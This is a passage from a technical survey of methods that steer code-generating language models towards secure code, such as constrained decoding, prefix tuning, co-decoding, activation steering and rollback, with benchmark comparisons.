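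After this training, a label at the start of a line means the model is about to write a line like the labelled ones. During generation, the decoder sets the probability of every label to zero and takes the next most likely continuation. Unlike a completability test, a label is a prediction about a line that doesn't exist yet, so the decoder can act before the first character of the faulty line.

The test used 176 places where a real contract had a vulnerable line. The researchers could classify 173 of the original model's completions, and 123 of those (71%) were vulnerable. After the extra training but without blocking, 129 of 176 completions were vulnerable, and the model had correctly labelled 60 of them. Many of the misses were repeats of the same fault in the same contract. Without those repeats, the model had labelled 58 of 93 (62%). When the decoder blocked the labels, 39 of these 58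 completions became secure and 19 remained vulnerable.

Storhaug and colleagues conclude that the method raises the share of secure completions from 30% to 60%. This looks too high, because they combine a recognition rate that excludes the repeats with a vulnerability rate that includes them. Including the repeats in both rates gives about 50%.

Completions counted as "secure" include those that contain no code. In around half of the examples, the model found no alternative and produced only whitespace. Storhaug and colleagues accept this because they consider no code better than vulnerable code, which is reasonable for a suggestion in an editor but not for an agent that has to finish a task. In another example, the model avoided a risky time check but also dropped a balance check, so a developer who kept the next line would have to add a check against integer overflow. In a better case,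 the model replaced a test of the current time, which an attacker may be able to manipulate, with a test of a stored refund flag.

The method guarantees only that the label will not appear. The model can still write the vulnerable line without it, as the 19 failures suggest. The approach makes sense for a team that has a few hundred labelled faults and no usable analyser for its language, provided the team tests whether the resulting code works.

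### Requiring safe calls and checks

A constraint can also demand that certain text appear. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, wrote such constraints for CodeGuard+, their benchmark of 91 tasks in Python, C and C++ that cover 34 CWEs. These are some of them:

| Task | Required text | Blocked text |
|---|---|---|
| Return an image from a folder | `send_from_directory` | `send_file`, `os.path.join` |
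| Ping an address | none | the visitor's variable after `+` or `%`, or inside `format()` |
| Load data from YAML | `yaml.safe_load` | `yaml.load` |
| Return an array element | `if (i >= 0 && i < size)` | none |
| Copy text into newly allocated memory | `if (buf == NULL)` | none |
| Save statistics after freeing a buffer | none | `buffer` |

To enforce them, Fu and colleagues developed constrained beam sampling. A beam is one of several unfinished programs that the decoder extends in parallel, 25 in their experiments. At each step, the decoder does the following:

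1. It samples next tokens for each beam and avoids those that might lead to a blocked phrase.
2. It also extends beams with the next token of a required phrase, whether or not the model finds that token likely.
3. It groups the candidates by how much of the required text they contain.
4. It keeps the most probable candidates from each group.

The grouping matters because a beam with forced tokens usually has a low probability. In a single ranking, beams without the required check would tend to displace it.

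Fu and colleagues ran the method on seven open models and counted a program as insecure if either of two static analysers, CodeQL or Sonar, flagged it. "Secure and working" below means the secure-and-functional rate. SVEN is CodeGen-2.7B trained with prefix tuning.

| Model | Working, plain beams | Working, constrained | Secure and working, plain beams | Secure and working, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
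| CodeGen-2.7B | 61.4% | 61.1% | 33.8% | 51.3% |
| SVEN | 55.2% | 54.2% | 36.3% | 46.3% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 77.6% | 70.8% | 46.1% | 59.6% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 78.4% | 76.2% | 50.5% | 59.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 82.2% | 72.2% | 49.9% | 58.5% |
| DeepseekCoder-33B | 80.7% | 71.9% | 46.6% | 58.0% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 81.7% | 69.8% | 49.0% | 60.9% |

Under the constraints, the share of programs that were both secure and working rose by roughly 9 to 17 percentage points. The insecure share of working programs, calculated by dividing the columns, fell from 34–45% to 13–22%. Every model also wrote working programs less often, and CodeLlama-34B's rate fell by almost 12 points.

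These are large gains, but the comparison favours the constrained method. The decoder didn't always satisfy the constraints, so Fu and colleagues generated up to 100 programs per task until they had ten that did. Plain beam sampling had only ten attempts and no such filter. It would have been useful to see how well plain sampling does if one discards the programs that lack the required text.

The other advantage is that each constraint contains part of the answer. Whoever writes it has to know, for example, that a task risks path traversal and that `send_from_directory` prevents it. Fu and colleagues say that an undergraduate security course is enough preparation, which is probably true for tasks of a few lines whose weakness is already known. Six of the seven models exceeded GPT-4's secure-and-functional rate of 47.5%, but GPT-4 received no constraints, so the comparison is weak evidence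 about the models themselves.

All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models write secure code more often without help. The gain might be much smaller with a model that already writes `yaml.safe_load` on its own.

The method guarantees only that certain text is present or absent, so code that meets its constraints can still be unsafe. A null check satisfies its constraint even if it comes after the first use of the pointer, though Fu and colleagues stress that the code's safety depends on the check's position. The blocked phrases for the ping task don't cover Python's f-strings, so `f"ping -c 1 {host}"` passes, although it is just as dangerous as the version with a plus sign. A decoder that enforces such phrases should work alongside an analyser that checks data flow.

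### Permitting only valid names and types

Agrawal and colleagues introduced monitor-guided decoding in 2023. It uses a static analyser to constrain the tokens a model can generate. Nagy and colleagues describe a monitor as a link between the decoder and analyses such as those from a language server, the program that supplies an editor with its suggestions. According to Li and colleagues, the method focuses on places where code accesses a member of an object. After `conn.`, for example, the analyser can list the members of `conn`, and the decoder removes tokens that match none of them.

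Consulting the analyser only at such points saves a lot of work, and the analyser can use information from other files in the project. Li and colleagues criticise the method for accepting long tokens that begin correctly and end wrongly. For example, if `name` is a valid member that contains text and the vocabulary has a token `name()`, the method accepts that token because it begins with a permitted name, even though a program can't call text. Li and colleagues' own method, token healing, keeps the part of a token that fits and makes the next token start with that part, so the checker can test the rest against the next piece of grammar.

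The constraint stops the model from using members that don't exist, but it doesn't prevent vulnerabilities. A team could remove dangerous members from the list, but after `os.` this would cause the same problem as in the worked example.

Type-constrained decoding checks whole expressions. Mündler and colleagues found that 94% of the compilation errors in generated TypeScript came from failed type checks and 6% were syntax errors, so a mask that enforces only grammar would miss nearly all of them.

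Their checker is a prefix automaton, a set of states and transitions in which every reachable state can still lead to a finished, well-typed program. Each state stores the position in the syntax tree, the declared variables and the type that the surrounding code expects. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` expects a string. The checker proceeds as follows:

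1. It looks up the type of `num` and the type that the argument must have.
2. It searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations such as member access and function calls.
3. It finds a path from number to string through `.toString` and a call.
4. It permits a continuation with `.toString()` and rejects a comma, because the comma would end the argument while it is still a number.

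CodeLlama 34B had chosen the comma without the type constraint. With it, the model completed the program correctly.

Across models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, the method more than halved compilation errors when the models wrote new code or translated existing code. The number of working programs rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% on these tasks, since a well-typed program can still do the wrong thing. When the models repaired code that didn't compile, the number of working programs rose by an average of 37%.

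If generation finishes, the program is well typed within the supported part of TypeScript. It can still allow injection if harmless and dangerous text share the type `string`. A project can separate the two by having its database function accept only a special type, `SafeQuery`, which can be produced only from fixed text or by a function that binds values. The type constraint would then prevent the model from passing a visitor's text directly to the database. The permitted language must exclude type casts, which would let the model relabel any string as `SafeQuery`. Mündler and colleagues tested only ordinary types, so it is still unknown how well models write code under such a constraint.

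### Testing what the program means

Type-constrained decoding needs a new automaton for each kind of property. ChopChop separates the language from the constraint. The user supplies a grammar for the language and one or more pruners for the constraint. A pruner is a function that takes a set of possible programs and removes those that violate the constraint.

Nagy and colleagues explain it with a toy task, which is to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. Suppose the model has written `1+2`. ChopChop then works in four stages:

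1. It splits the text into units and records that `2` may be a finished number or the beginning of a longer one such as `221`.
2. It builds a finite description of all syntax trees that could still result, even though there are infinitely many.
3. It applies the pruners, which remove trees with even numbers or an odd total.
4. It checks whether any tree remains.

Another `+` would make the 2 a complete even number and leave no tree, so the decoder rejects that `+`. Another `2` is acceptable because `1+221` is a solution.

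Nagy and colleagues applied ChopChop to type safety in a subset of TypeScript and to programs that must be equivalent to a given one. In both cases, it satisfied the constraint more often than unconstrained generation and generation with grammar rules alone. Their type checker is complete but not sound, so it never excludes a well-typed program but may let generation reach a dead end. They note that no checker for this problem can be both sound and complete. Mündler and colleagues chose soundness instead, which avoids dead ends but may reject some valid programs.

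Neither application is about security. A pruner could easily ban `eval` or require the argument of `os.system` to be a fixed string, because both rules concern the shape of the tree. Rules about values are harder to enforce. For example, `10 / a` is safe only if `a` cannot be zero at that point, and Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGDECODE* that ChopChop would need a separate symbol for every possible value.

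AGDecode therefore hands such questions to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas. The user attaches a condition to each grammar rule, for example that a divisor must not be zero. AGDecode fills the unwritten parts of the program with placeholders, turns the whole into formulas, and asks whether some way of filling the placeholders avoids every error. Maghera and colleagues give this unfinished C function:

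```c
void foo(int num) {
    int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
    *x = 16 / num;
```

The allocation may fail and `num` may be zero, and no later line can prevent either error. A decoder enforcing these conditions has to block the dereference of `x` and the division by `num` unless the code above them contains the necessary checks.

The researchers enforced three properties in a subset of C: no null-pointer dereference, no division by zero and no use of an uninitialised variable. CodeLlama-13B wrote programs for 77 tasks at three temperatures, which control how random the sampling is. In one task, the decoder allowed `arr[` after `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if the pointer is null. When they deleted the assertion, the decoder blocked the bracket.

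AGDecode is sound and complete in theory, but only if its solver always finds the answer. In practice, the solver had a five-second limit per query and timed out on 21.7% to 25.4% of queries. Rejecting an invalid prefix typically took 1 or 2 milliseconds, while confirming a valid one took a median of 1.1 to 2.0 seconds. At the lowest temperature, the 912 timeouts alone took about a minute per task.

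When the solver gives no answer, a checker can reject the token, which preserves the guarantee but excludes good code, or accept it and rely on a later check. Maghera and colleagues accepted such tokens, but their prototype couldn't backtrack to replace the token responsible when a later check failed.

The delays depended more on where the check fell than on the program's length. In `arr[i`, the `i` could be a variable, the start of `i + 1` or the start of a longer name, and the solver has to consider them all. Once the statement is complete, the solver's problem is much simpler. Maghera and colleagues conclude that checks at statement boundaries can be practical even where checks after every token are not.

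Some prefixes also satisfied the conditions but left the model little chance of completing the code sensibly. After `*`, the model had to write a dereference, and if no pointer was safe to use, the generation almost always failed. After `arr`, by contrast, it could still write the comparison `arr == NULL`.

AGDecode guarantees the three properties only as far as the user's conditions describe C correctly. It has no full model of memory, so it can't enforce memory safety in general. Maghera and colleagues don't report how many of the programs worked, and their prompt told the model to check pointer arguments, so the experiment shows that the method is feasible but not that it makes code safer.

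### Choosing constraints for a security rule

The real security property is usually undecidable, so the practical approach is to enforce a stricter rule that a checker can decide. For example, "no visitor can change the query" becomes "the query must be a fixed string". The stricter rule forbids some safe programs, and whether that is acceptable depends on the project. The constraints below are untested proposals based on the methods above.

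| Weakness | Possible constraint | Gap or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weak hash, `eval`, unsafe deserialisation | Refuse the name of the function | The code may reach the same function under another name |
| Flask cookie without the Secure flag | Refuse the closing bracket until the call contains `secure=True` | Blocks code that reads the setting from a configuration file |
| SQL injection | Accept only a fixed string as the query, with separate values | Blocks safe queries that choose a column at run time |
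| Null pointer, division by zero | Require a solver to confirm that a check comes first | Slow, and limited to the modelled part of the language |
| Unreleased lock | Refuse `return` while the function holds the lock | Misses exceptions, and blocks functions whose caller releases the lock |
| Missing authorisation | Require a permission decorator on every route | The decorator may check for a login but not for ownership of the record |

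Race conditions and errors in business logic usually have no such constraint, because no particular token makes the program wrong.

Livshits is more optimistic about local constraints. He argues that decoders should enforce hard rules such as bounds checks before array accesses and sanitisation before HTML output, and points to PatchDB, a collection of security fixes, most of which are only one or two lines long. Such short fixes suggest that a decoder could often insert the missing code, but not that it could recognise what is missing. For example, a permission check may fit on one line, but writing it requires knowing who may read which record.

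Restricting the available functions can make the problem easier. Li and colleagues generated video game scripts in sLua, a small typed variant of Lua. They limited the language and designed the game's functions so that they could guarantee the scripts terminate and run without errors. A company could offer the model a database function that accepts only fixed queries, and constrain the model to use it. This takes more preparation than writing a list of banned names, but it leaves the model a safe way to query the database.

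A simple ban can work when the safe code begins with the text the model has already written. After `yaml.`, the decoder can block `load`, and the model can continue with `safe_load`. After `hashlib.`, the decoder can block `md5`, and the model can continue with `sha256`. The repair for `os.system` begins with a different module, so a ban that takes effect after `os.` comes too late if the decoder can't delete text it has already written.

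## Shifting the model's probabilities towards secure code

If the model were more likely to begin with `subprocess` than with `os`, the decoder might never need to ban `os.system`. Researchers have raised the probability of secure code by putting trained vectors in front of the prompt, by consulting a second model at every token, and by changing the model's internal activations. These methods don't check the code or forbid any output, so they make insecure code rarer but can't rule it out.

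### Trained vectors in front of the prompt

A language model stores a set of vectors, its hidden states, for every token it has read, and uses them to compute the next token's probabilities. Before the first token there are normally none. In *Large Language Models for Code*, He and Vechev (2023) use SVEN, the prefix-tuning method mentioned earlier, to add artificial ones. Training tunes these vectors to favour secure code, while the model's own weights stay the same. This "prefix" contains no code and adds about 0.1% to the model's parameters.

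SVEN has one set of vectors for secure code and another for vulnerable code, which lets researchers test how far an attacker could degrade the model. The training data cover nine CWEs and consist of 803 pairs of functions from GitHub, each pair showing a function before and after a security fix. In one pair, the fix adds a call to `markupsafe.escape` so that a visitor can't inject a script into a web page.

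Most of the code in a pair is identical, so only the changed tokens carry information about security. SVEN marks them with a mask mₜ, which is 1 for changed tokens and 0 for the rest. Training then minimises a sum of three losses. Here c is the property (secure or vulnerable), and every probability also depends on the tokens before xₜ:

L₁ = −Σ mₜ × log P(xₜ | c)

L₂ = −Σ mₜ × log [P(xₜ | c) / (P(xₜ | c) + P(xₜ | not c))]

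L₃ = Σ (1 − mₜ) × KL(P(· | c) ‖ P(·))

L = L₁ + 4 × L₂ + 1.6 × L₃

L₁ makes the secure vectors favour the tokens of the fix. L₂ widens the gap between the probabilities that the secure and vulnerable vectors give the same token. If the secure vectors give the `escape` token a probability of 0.6 and the vulnerable ones give it 0.2, the ratio is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. The loss falls towards zero as the gap widens. L₃ applies only to unchanged code. It uses KL, which measures how much two distributions differ, to keep the model close to its original behaviour where the code doesn't affect security. The weights are a compromise for CodeGen-2.7B, because a larger weight on L₂ damaged the model's ability to write working code and a larger one on L₃ weakened the effect on security.

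He and Vechev tested the method on 18 short tasks. They generated 25 completions per task, removed duplicates and code that didn't compile, and ran CodeQL on the rest. The security rate is the share of these remaining completions that CodeQL found no vulnerabilities in. For CodeGen-2.7B, the secure vectors raised this rate from 59% to 92%, the increase Livshits cites, and the vulnerable vectors lowered it to 36.8%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises with unit tests, the share of working programs fell from 14.0% to 11.7%.

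The effect was weaker for CWEs outside the training data. The security rate rose from 53.4% to 77.1% on four of them, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% on another thirteen. A training set 19 times as large, which He and Vechev had not cleaned by hand, gave worse results for both security and functional correctness.

### Secure code that does not work

The two tests used different tasks, so the gain in security could come partly from code that no longer does its job.

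Fu and colleagues raised this objection and measured both properties on the same programs. With ordinary sampling, 71.9% of SVEN's programs were secure, but only 29.1% were both secure and working. The latter figure was 3.1 percentage points higher than the unmodified model's, while the share of working programs was 6.9 points lower. Most of the apparent gain disappears in this test, although its tasks differ from the ones He and Vechev used.

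The problem also occurs with methods other than SVEN. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) tested StarCoder2-7B with a comment asking for secure code at the top of each prompt. The security rate rose from 61.3% to 81.7%, but the secure-and-functional rate fell from 45.5% to 13.7%, and many of the outputs contained only comments. The paper also tested SafeCoder, a later method from He and Vechev's group that trains the model on security fixes and on following instructions. With CodeLlama-7B on CWEval, working programs fell from 40.5% to 8.8%, and secure and working ones from 19.0% to 4.6%. This test asked the models to complete code, which may have put a model trained on instructions at a disadvantage.

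He and Vechev reply that the losses on HumanEval are small and acceptable given the gain in security. This doesn't answer the objection, because HumanEval doesn't test whether the supposedly secure programs work. A better defence is that SVEN's secure-and-functional rate rose in Fu and colleagues' tests, though only by about three points.

### Asking a second model at every token

SVEN needs access to the model's hidden states and separate training for every model. Li, Yan and colleagues, in *CoSec*, leave the large model alone and put a small one beside it. The small model comes from the same family, so both have the same vocabulary, and further training on SVEN's data makes it favour secure code. Let B(t) be the large model's probability for token t, and S(t) the small model's. At each step, CoSec does the following:

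1. The small model draws a token t from its own distribution.
2. CoSec accepts t if B(t) / S(t) is greater than a threshold a, normally 0.3.
3. Otherwise, the large model draws a token from its distribution.

The large model thus has a veto over tokens that it finds much less likely than the small model does. The result is a mixture of the two distributions. If A(t) is 1 for tokens that pass the test and 0 for the others, and r is the total probability of a rejection, the chance of writing t is

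P′(t) = S(t) × A(t) + r × B(t)

Suppose the model has written `cmd = "ping -c 1 " + ` in the `ping` function. The token `host` leads to a command injection. The token `shlex` leads to `shlex.quote(host)`, which is safe, and `quote` is the same function under its short name. The probabilities are invented:

| Next token | Large model, B | Small model, S | B / S | Accepted | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
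| `host` | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.50 | yes | 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.34 |
| `shlex` | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.42 | yes | 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65 |
| `quote` | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | no | 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01 |

The chance of a safe continuation rises from 30% to 66%. But `quote` is now less likely than it was without the small model, even though the small model gave it a higher probability than the large model did. A rejected token has only a second, smaller chance of being chosen, when the large model draws a token. Co-decoding therefore strengthens the large model's existing tendency to write safe code, and does little where the safe token is very improbable. A lower threshold would accept `quote` too. With CodeGen-2.7B, the security rate was 75.9% at a threshold of 0.1 and 60.4% at 0.9, but a low threshold also produced fewer working programs.

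CoSec raised the security rate of six models by 3 to 12 percentage points at the normal threshold and with moderate randomness in sampling. On HumanEval, five of the six models wrote fewer working programs on the first attempt, and CodeGen-6.1B's success rate fell from 17.7% to 13.4%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they measured security and function separately, so the objection to SVEN's results also applies to theirs. Running both models took 2% to 27% longer than running the large one alone.

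### When the second model is unsure

The acceptance rule has a flaw, which Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) analyse mathematically in *CoGATE*. Because S(t) is in the denominator, a token passes more easily when the small model gives it a low probability. A small model that has never seen a certain kind of fault may spread its probability over the whole vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, each then has a probability of 0.00002, and CoSec accepts any token to which the large model gives more than 0.000006. If 500 tokens exceed that threshold, the decoder has a 1% chance at such a step of writing one of them at random, without regard to security, and a single wrong token can break a program.

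Their remedy, CoGate, lets the small model intervene only when it is confident. One version measures confidence by the highest probability in S. The other uses 1 − H(S) / log V, where V is the size of the vocabulary and H is the entropy, which is large when the distribution is flat. In the worked example, the highest probability is 0.60, so the small model would propose a token with a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.7. Thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7 worked best with StarCoder-7B, while 0.1 did more harm than good.

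Hu and colleagues also retested CoSec+, a successor to CoSec whose small model first learns to imitate the large one, which provides an independent test of co-decoding. The CoGate figures below are for its entropy version. "Secure and working" is the secure-and-functional rate on CWEval, and the security rate comes from He and Vechev's tasks.

| Model | Secure and working, unmodified | With CoSec+ | With CoGate | Security rate, unmodified | With CoSec+ | With CoGate |
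|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 7.9% | 9.8% | 10.9% | 52.7% | 56.2% | 66.5% |
| CodeGen-6.1B | 10.5% | 11.2% | 12.6% | 61.3% | 57.2% | 64.5% |
| StarCoder-1B | 8.1% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 40.9% | 56.4% | 37.7% |
| StarCoder-7B | 10.9% | 12.7% | 13.1% | 70.8% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.2% | 11.0% | 12.4% | 72.1% | 71.5% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 13.6% | 16.4% | 19.8% | 69.6% | 68.0% | 70.5% |

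CoSec+ raised the secure-and-functional rate for every model, so its benefit doesn't come only from generating broken code. But the gains were small (0.7 to 2.8 points), and the security rate fell for three of the six models. CoGate did somewhat better, but its developers ran the test and chose its confidence limits on a separate part of the same benchmark. Their headline gain of 12.6 points is for Qwen2.5-Coder, with a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts is secure and works. With one attempt, the gain over CoSec+ would be 3.4 points.

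CoSec also depends on how well its small model generalises from its training data, as *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) mentions. With CodeGen-2.7B, CoSec doubled the security rate for hard-coded credentials, which were not in the training data, but the rate for wrong file permissions (CWE-732) fell from 70% to 48%. SVEN, which learned from the same data, also did worse on one of the file-permission tasks.

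### Steering the activations

Wendlinger and colleagues change the large model's computation directly. For each token, a model passes a vector through its layers, and each layer adds to it. Llama3.1-8B has 32 layers, and its vector has 4,096 numbers, called activations. If one direction in the space of these vectors corresponds to secure code, adding a vector in that direction should make secure code more likely.

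They find the direction as follows:

1. They take pairs of code snippets that do the same job, one secure and one vulnerable, and put both into a prompt as options (A) and (B), in random order.
2. They append the letter of the secure option and record the activations at that letter, then do the same with the vulnerable option.
3. They subtract the second set of activations from the first and average the differences over all pairs.
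4. They add the resulting vector at each layer in turn and choose the layer where it most often changes the model's answer.

With n pairs, the direction v and the update at the chosen layer are

v = (1/n) × Σ (a_secure − a_vulnerable)

a ← a + α × v

where α sets the strength, normally 1. The update applies to every token, including those in the prompt. Fifty pairs are enough for a stable direction, and the best layer was the 12th or 13th in most models. A direction found with Python code also worked for other languages.

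Wendlinger and colleagues tested the method on the benchmark of Fu and colleagues, with two static analysers as the security oracle:

| Model | Working, unsteered | Working, steered | Secure and working, unsteered | Secure and working, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 52.9% | 53.1% | 33.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 75.9% | 78.8% | 49.7% | 52.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.2% | 76.5% | 44.2% | 48.7% |
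| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3% | 84.4% | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 68.1% | 65.7% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 73.0% | 72.9% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

The secure-and-functional rate rose for all six models, by 0.9 to 7.5 points, and only CodeLlama produced noticeably fewer working programs. The paper also gives a lower result for steered Mistral, 42.2%, but that row nearly matches the one for unsteered CodeLlama and is probably a copying error. On CWEval, which runs the programs, four models gained 1.1 to 3.3 points.

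To check that the direction matters, they also steered Llama3.1-8B with random vectors of the same length. With these, 49.0% of the programs were both secure and functional, about the same as without steering. Steering in the opposite direction was a less convincing check. It should have made the code worse, but the share of secure and functional programs rose by almost a percentage point for Llama3.1-8B and CodeLlama, which is within the margin of error.

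Steering Llama3.1-8B at three times the normal strength gave a higher security rate than steering at normal strength, but its secure-and-functional rate fell below that of the unsteered model. Tuning the strength by the security rate alone would therefore lead to the wrong setting.

*DeepGuard* (2026) also draws on several layers, because the last layer may be a poor source of information about security. It combines this with extra training and with guidance during generation, and it improved security in five code models.

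### Whether the model represents a flaw while writing it

If a direction for security exists, a checker could read it as well as change it. Wendlinger and colleagues conclude from several kinds of evidence that models often represent a vulnerability internally while they are generating it.

In the multiple-choice prompts, the activations for secure and vulnerable answers formed two clearly separate groups at layer 15 of Llama3.1-8B, but not at layers 5 or 25. The directions found with Python, C++ and Java code were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.58 to 0.95, where 1 means identical. Their similarity to a direction for working code was much lower, at 0.02 to 0.44. The model therefore seems to represent security and correctness largely separately, which may be why a method can improve one and damage the other.

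The activations also carry some information about the type of flaw. The researchers gave Llama3.1-8B vulnerable snippets with unsafe `eval` calls, unsafe deserialisation, memory errors or poor input validation. A simple classifier using the activations distinguished these four groups with an F1 of 0.72 at layer 14, compared with 0.41 at the first layer.

All of this evidence comes from finished snippets that the model read, so it shows that the model can distinguish secure from vulnerable code but is weaker evidence of what happens during writing. To examine writing, the paper compares two password functions token by token. The three tokens most aligned with the secure direction were in the secure function, and the three least aligned were in the one that used MD5. This is a single example, and the paper doesn't report how frequently the signal appears when a model writes a flaw, so the published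 measurements don't support the word "often".

The claim is still plausible because steering changed the code that models wrote, which would be surprising if the direction were unrelated to writing code. The claim also fits Han and colleagues' finding that reasoning models often identify a vulnerability but leave it in the code.

Wendlinger and colleagues suggest, but did not build, a detector that reads the activations during generation, raises an alarm when they point strongly away from the secure direction, and identifies the likely type of flaw. Some of its alarms would still be provisional, and it would need a very low error rate because it would make a prediction at every token.

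### Compared with an explicit analyser

| Method | Can it explain a finding? | What it needs from the model | What it can do about a flaw spread over several statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | Yes, with a rule, a line and often a path from source to sink | Only the code | Trace it, if a rule covers it |
| SVEN | No findings | Weights for training, hidden states in use | Make a safe step more likely |
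| CoSec | Can log which tokens the small model chose, but not why | Token probabilities and a shared vocabulary | Make a safe step more likely |
| Activation steering | Could give a score per token, but no reason | Activations at one layer | Make a safe step more likely |

An explanation of a finding lets a developer or the model check it and repair the code. Shifting the model's probabilities leaves no record, so it gives no warning when the steered model writes insecure code.

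Co-decoding is hard to use with a model that is available only as a service, because the acceptance rule needs the large model's probability for a token that the small model has chosen. Li and colleagues designed CoSec for such models, since it doesn't need their weights. In practice, though, all three methods are mainly for teams that run an open-weight model themselves, as is constrained decoding.

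When a flaw spans several statements, as in the `ping` function, a shift in probabilities can favour a check on line 3 or `shlex.quote` on line 4 without waiting for a final finding, as a token mask must. But these methods don't track whether the visitor's text is still unsafe when it reaches the shell. In one task involving another flaw of this kind, using a buffer after freeing it, SVEN lowered the security rate by 11 points.

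Even at SVEN's best security rate, about one completion in thirteen was insecure. Livshits argues that the most important flaws are usually rare, and that attackers can keep looking until they find them, so improving the average gives limited protection.

These methods therefore work best alongside a check that can reject code. When Wendlinger and colleagues added steering to constrained beam sampling, the secure-and-functional rate rose from 59.2% to 61.6% for Llama3.1-8B and from 62.4% to 63.5% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Steering alone reached 52.9% and 60.3%. For a team that already runs an analyser with an open-weight model, steering is the easiest addition to try, because it needs about 50 pairs of snippets and one vector addition per token.

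## Interrupting generation to warn the model or roll back

A checker that can pause the model has two options that a token mask lacks. It can delete code the model has already written, such as an `import os`, or it can insert a sentence explaining what is wrong with a shell command. Either way, the procedure has five steps:

1. **Stop.** A detector reports a finding, and the checker halts generation.
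2. **Delete.** The checker removes nothing, the flagged line, a larger block or the whole program.
3. **Explain.** It puts a message about the flaw into the code, the reasoning or the prompt.
4. **Resume.** The model continues from the text that is left.
5. **Cap the repeats.** The model may write the same flaw again, and some alarms are false, so the checker needs a limit on how often it interrupts.

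How much code to delete depends mainly on where the flawed code is. If the model writes straight into a file, the checker has to delete the flawed line, because no later line can repair it. A reasoning model's draft never reaches the user, so the checker can leave it in place and prompt the model for a better one. Of two systems from 2026, SecReason keeps the draft and adds a warning, while the harness of Lunghi and colleagues deletes the flagged code.

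### How far to roll back

Rollback was first used against ordinary programming errors. In *ROCODE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe is the first method to roll code back during decoding. ROCODE runs a compiler after every statement, and runs test inputs if the task supplies them. When it finds an error, it deletes the code back to the reported position. If the same error returns, or the report gives no line number, it goes back to the statement containing the token with the highest entropy, where the model was least certain what to write. It does this because the cause of an error often comes before the line where the error is detected, and because choices are easier to change where the model was uncertain.

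After a rollback, the model would probably write the same code again. ROCODE therefore lowers the probability of every token on the failed path by a factor of 0.9ᵏ, where k is the token's distance from the rollback point. A token ten steps along gets a factor of 0.35. If its probability was 0.90, it falls to 0.76 after the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The model would still usually choose that token, but the penalties accumulate with each failure. Tokens close to the error get the heaviest penalty, so most of the harmless code before it is penalized less.

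Jiang and colleagues compared several policies with CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval:

| Rollback policy | Working programs |
|---|---|
| Always restart from the beginning | 50.6% |
| Always return to the statement with the error | 51.2% |
| Always return to the statement with the highest entropy | 49.4% |
| Error position first, then highest entropy | 57.3% |
| The same, without penalties on the failed path | 50.7% |

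The three fixed rollback policies did about equally well, and a policy that started with a small rollback and went further back when the error returned did better. Plain sampling reached 26.7% with the same settings, and repairing finished programs reached 32.5%. ROCODE used 19.3% fewer tokens than the repair method but took about a quarter longer, mostly because of the compiler calls. Jiang and colleagues did not test it on vulnerabilities.

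A security checker also has to choose how far to roll back. In the `ping` function, a rule fires on `os.system(cmd)` in line 5. If the checker deletes only that line, line 4 still holds the command as a single string, and the model may well run it with `subprocess.run(cmd, shell=True)`. The checker should delete line 4 too, so that the model can write the command as a list of arguments instead.

Sometimes the rollback has to reach an import at the top of the file. Earlier code tends to influence what the model writes next, so if the import stays, the second attempt often repeats the first. The fix may also belong in the import itself. If a rule flags Python's standard XML parser, the simplest fix is to import `defusedxml`, a hardened replacement, but deleting only the line that calls the parser leaves the old import in place.

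If the flaw appears at token 400 of a program, however, going back to the import discards nearly 400 tokens, while deleting one line discards perhaps 10. The longer rollback therefore makes sense only when a smaller one has failed. For taint findings, a checker could also use the path from source to sink to return to the statement that first put the untrusted data into the command. This idea is untested, but unlike ROCODE, it doesn't need access to the model's probabilities.

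### Keeping the draft and adding a warning

When a rule fires, SecReason stops the model and appends a warning to the reasoning, without deleting anything. The warning contains the name of the flaw, its CWE number, the offending code, a suggested repair and a request to keep the functionality. If the same rule fires again, the warning's heading indicates that the issue persists.

The general technique of adding text during generation is older. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes inserting guidance at arbitrary points in a model's reasoning without retraining the model. The inserted text received more attention (the mechanism by which earlier tokens influence the next one) than instructions in the prompt did.

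To resume, SecReason sends the model the prompt, all the text so far and the warning. Many serving engines use prefix caching, which stores the intermediate results for text they have already processed. Since the old text is unchanged, these engines have to process only the warning.

The checker also has to update its own records. SecReason replays the kept text through its parser to rebuild its buffer of earlier code. It then discards any match that ends inside the kept text, because the flaw that caused the warning would otherwise immediately trigger another one. After three interruptions for the same rule, SecReason stops interrupting for that rule but keeps checking the others.

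Han and colleagues tested the repairs on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which they ran themselves because remote services don't allow this kind of intervention. They first ran each model five times on all 173 tasks without the repairs, then kept the tasks on which at least one run produced working but insecure code. This left 78 tasks for Qwen and 75 for Gemma.

SecReason's competitors included the strict security prompt and the repair loop described earlier. Another was INDICT, in which a safety critic and a helpfulness critic comment on a flagged program before the model rewrites it. The last was a prompt containing advice and secure examples for the CWE that the task was known to test. These are the secure-and-functional rates:

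| Method | Qwen, CWEval | Qwen, SecCodeBench | Gemma, CWEval | Gemma, SecCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
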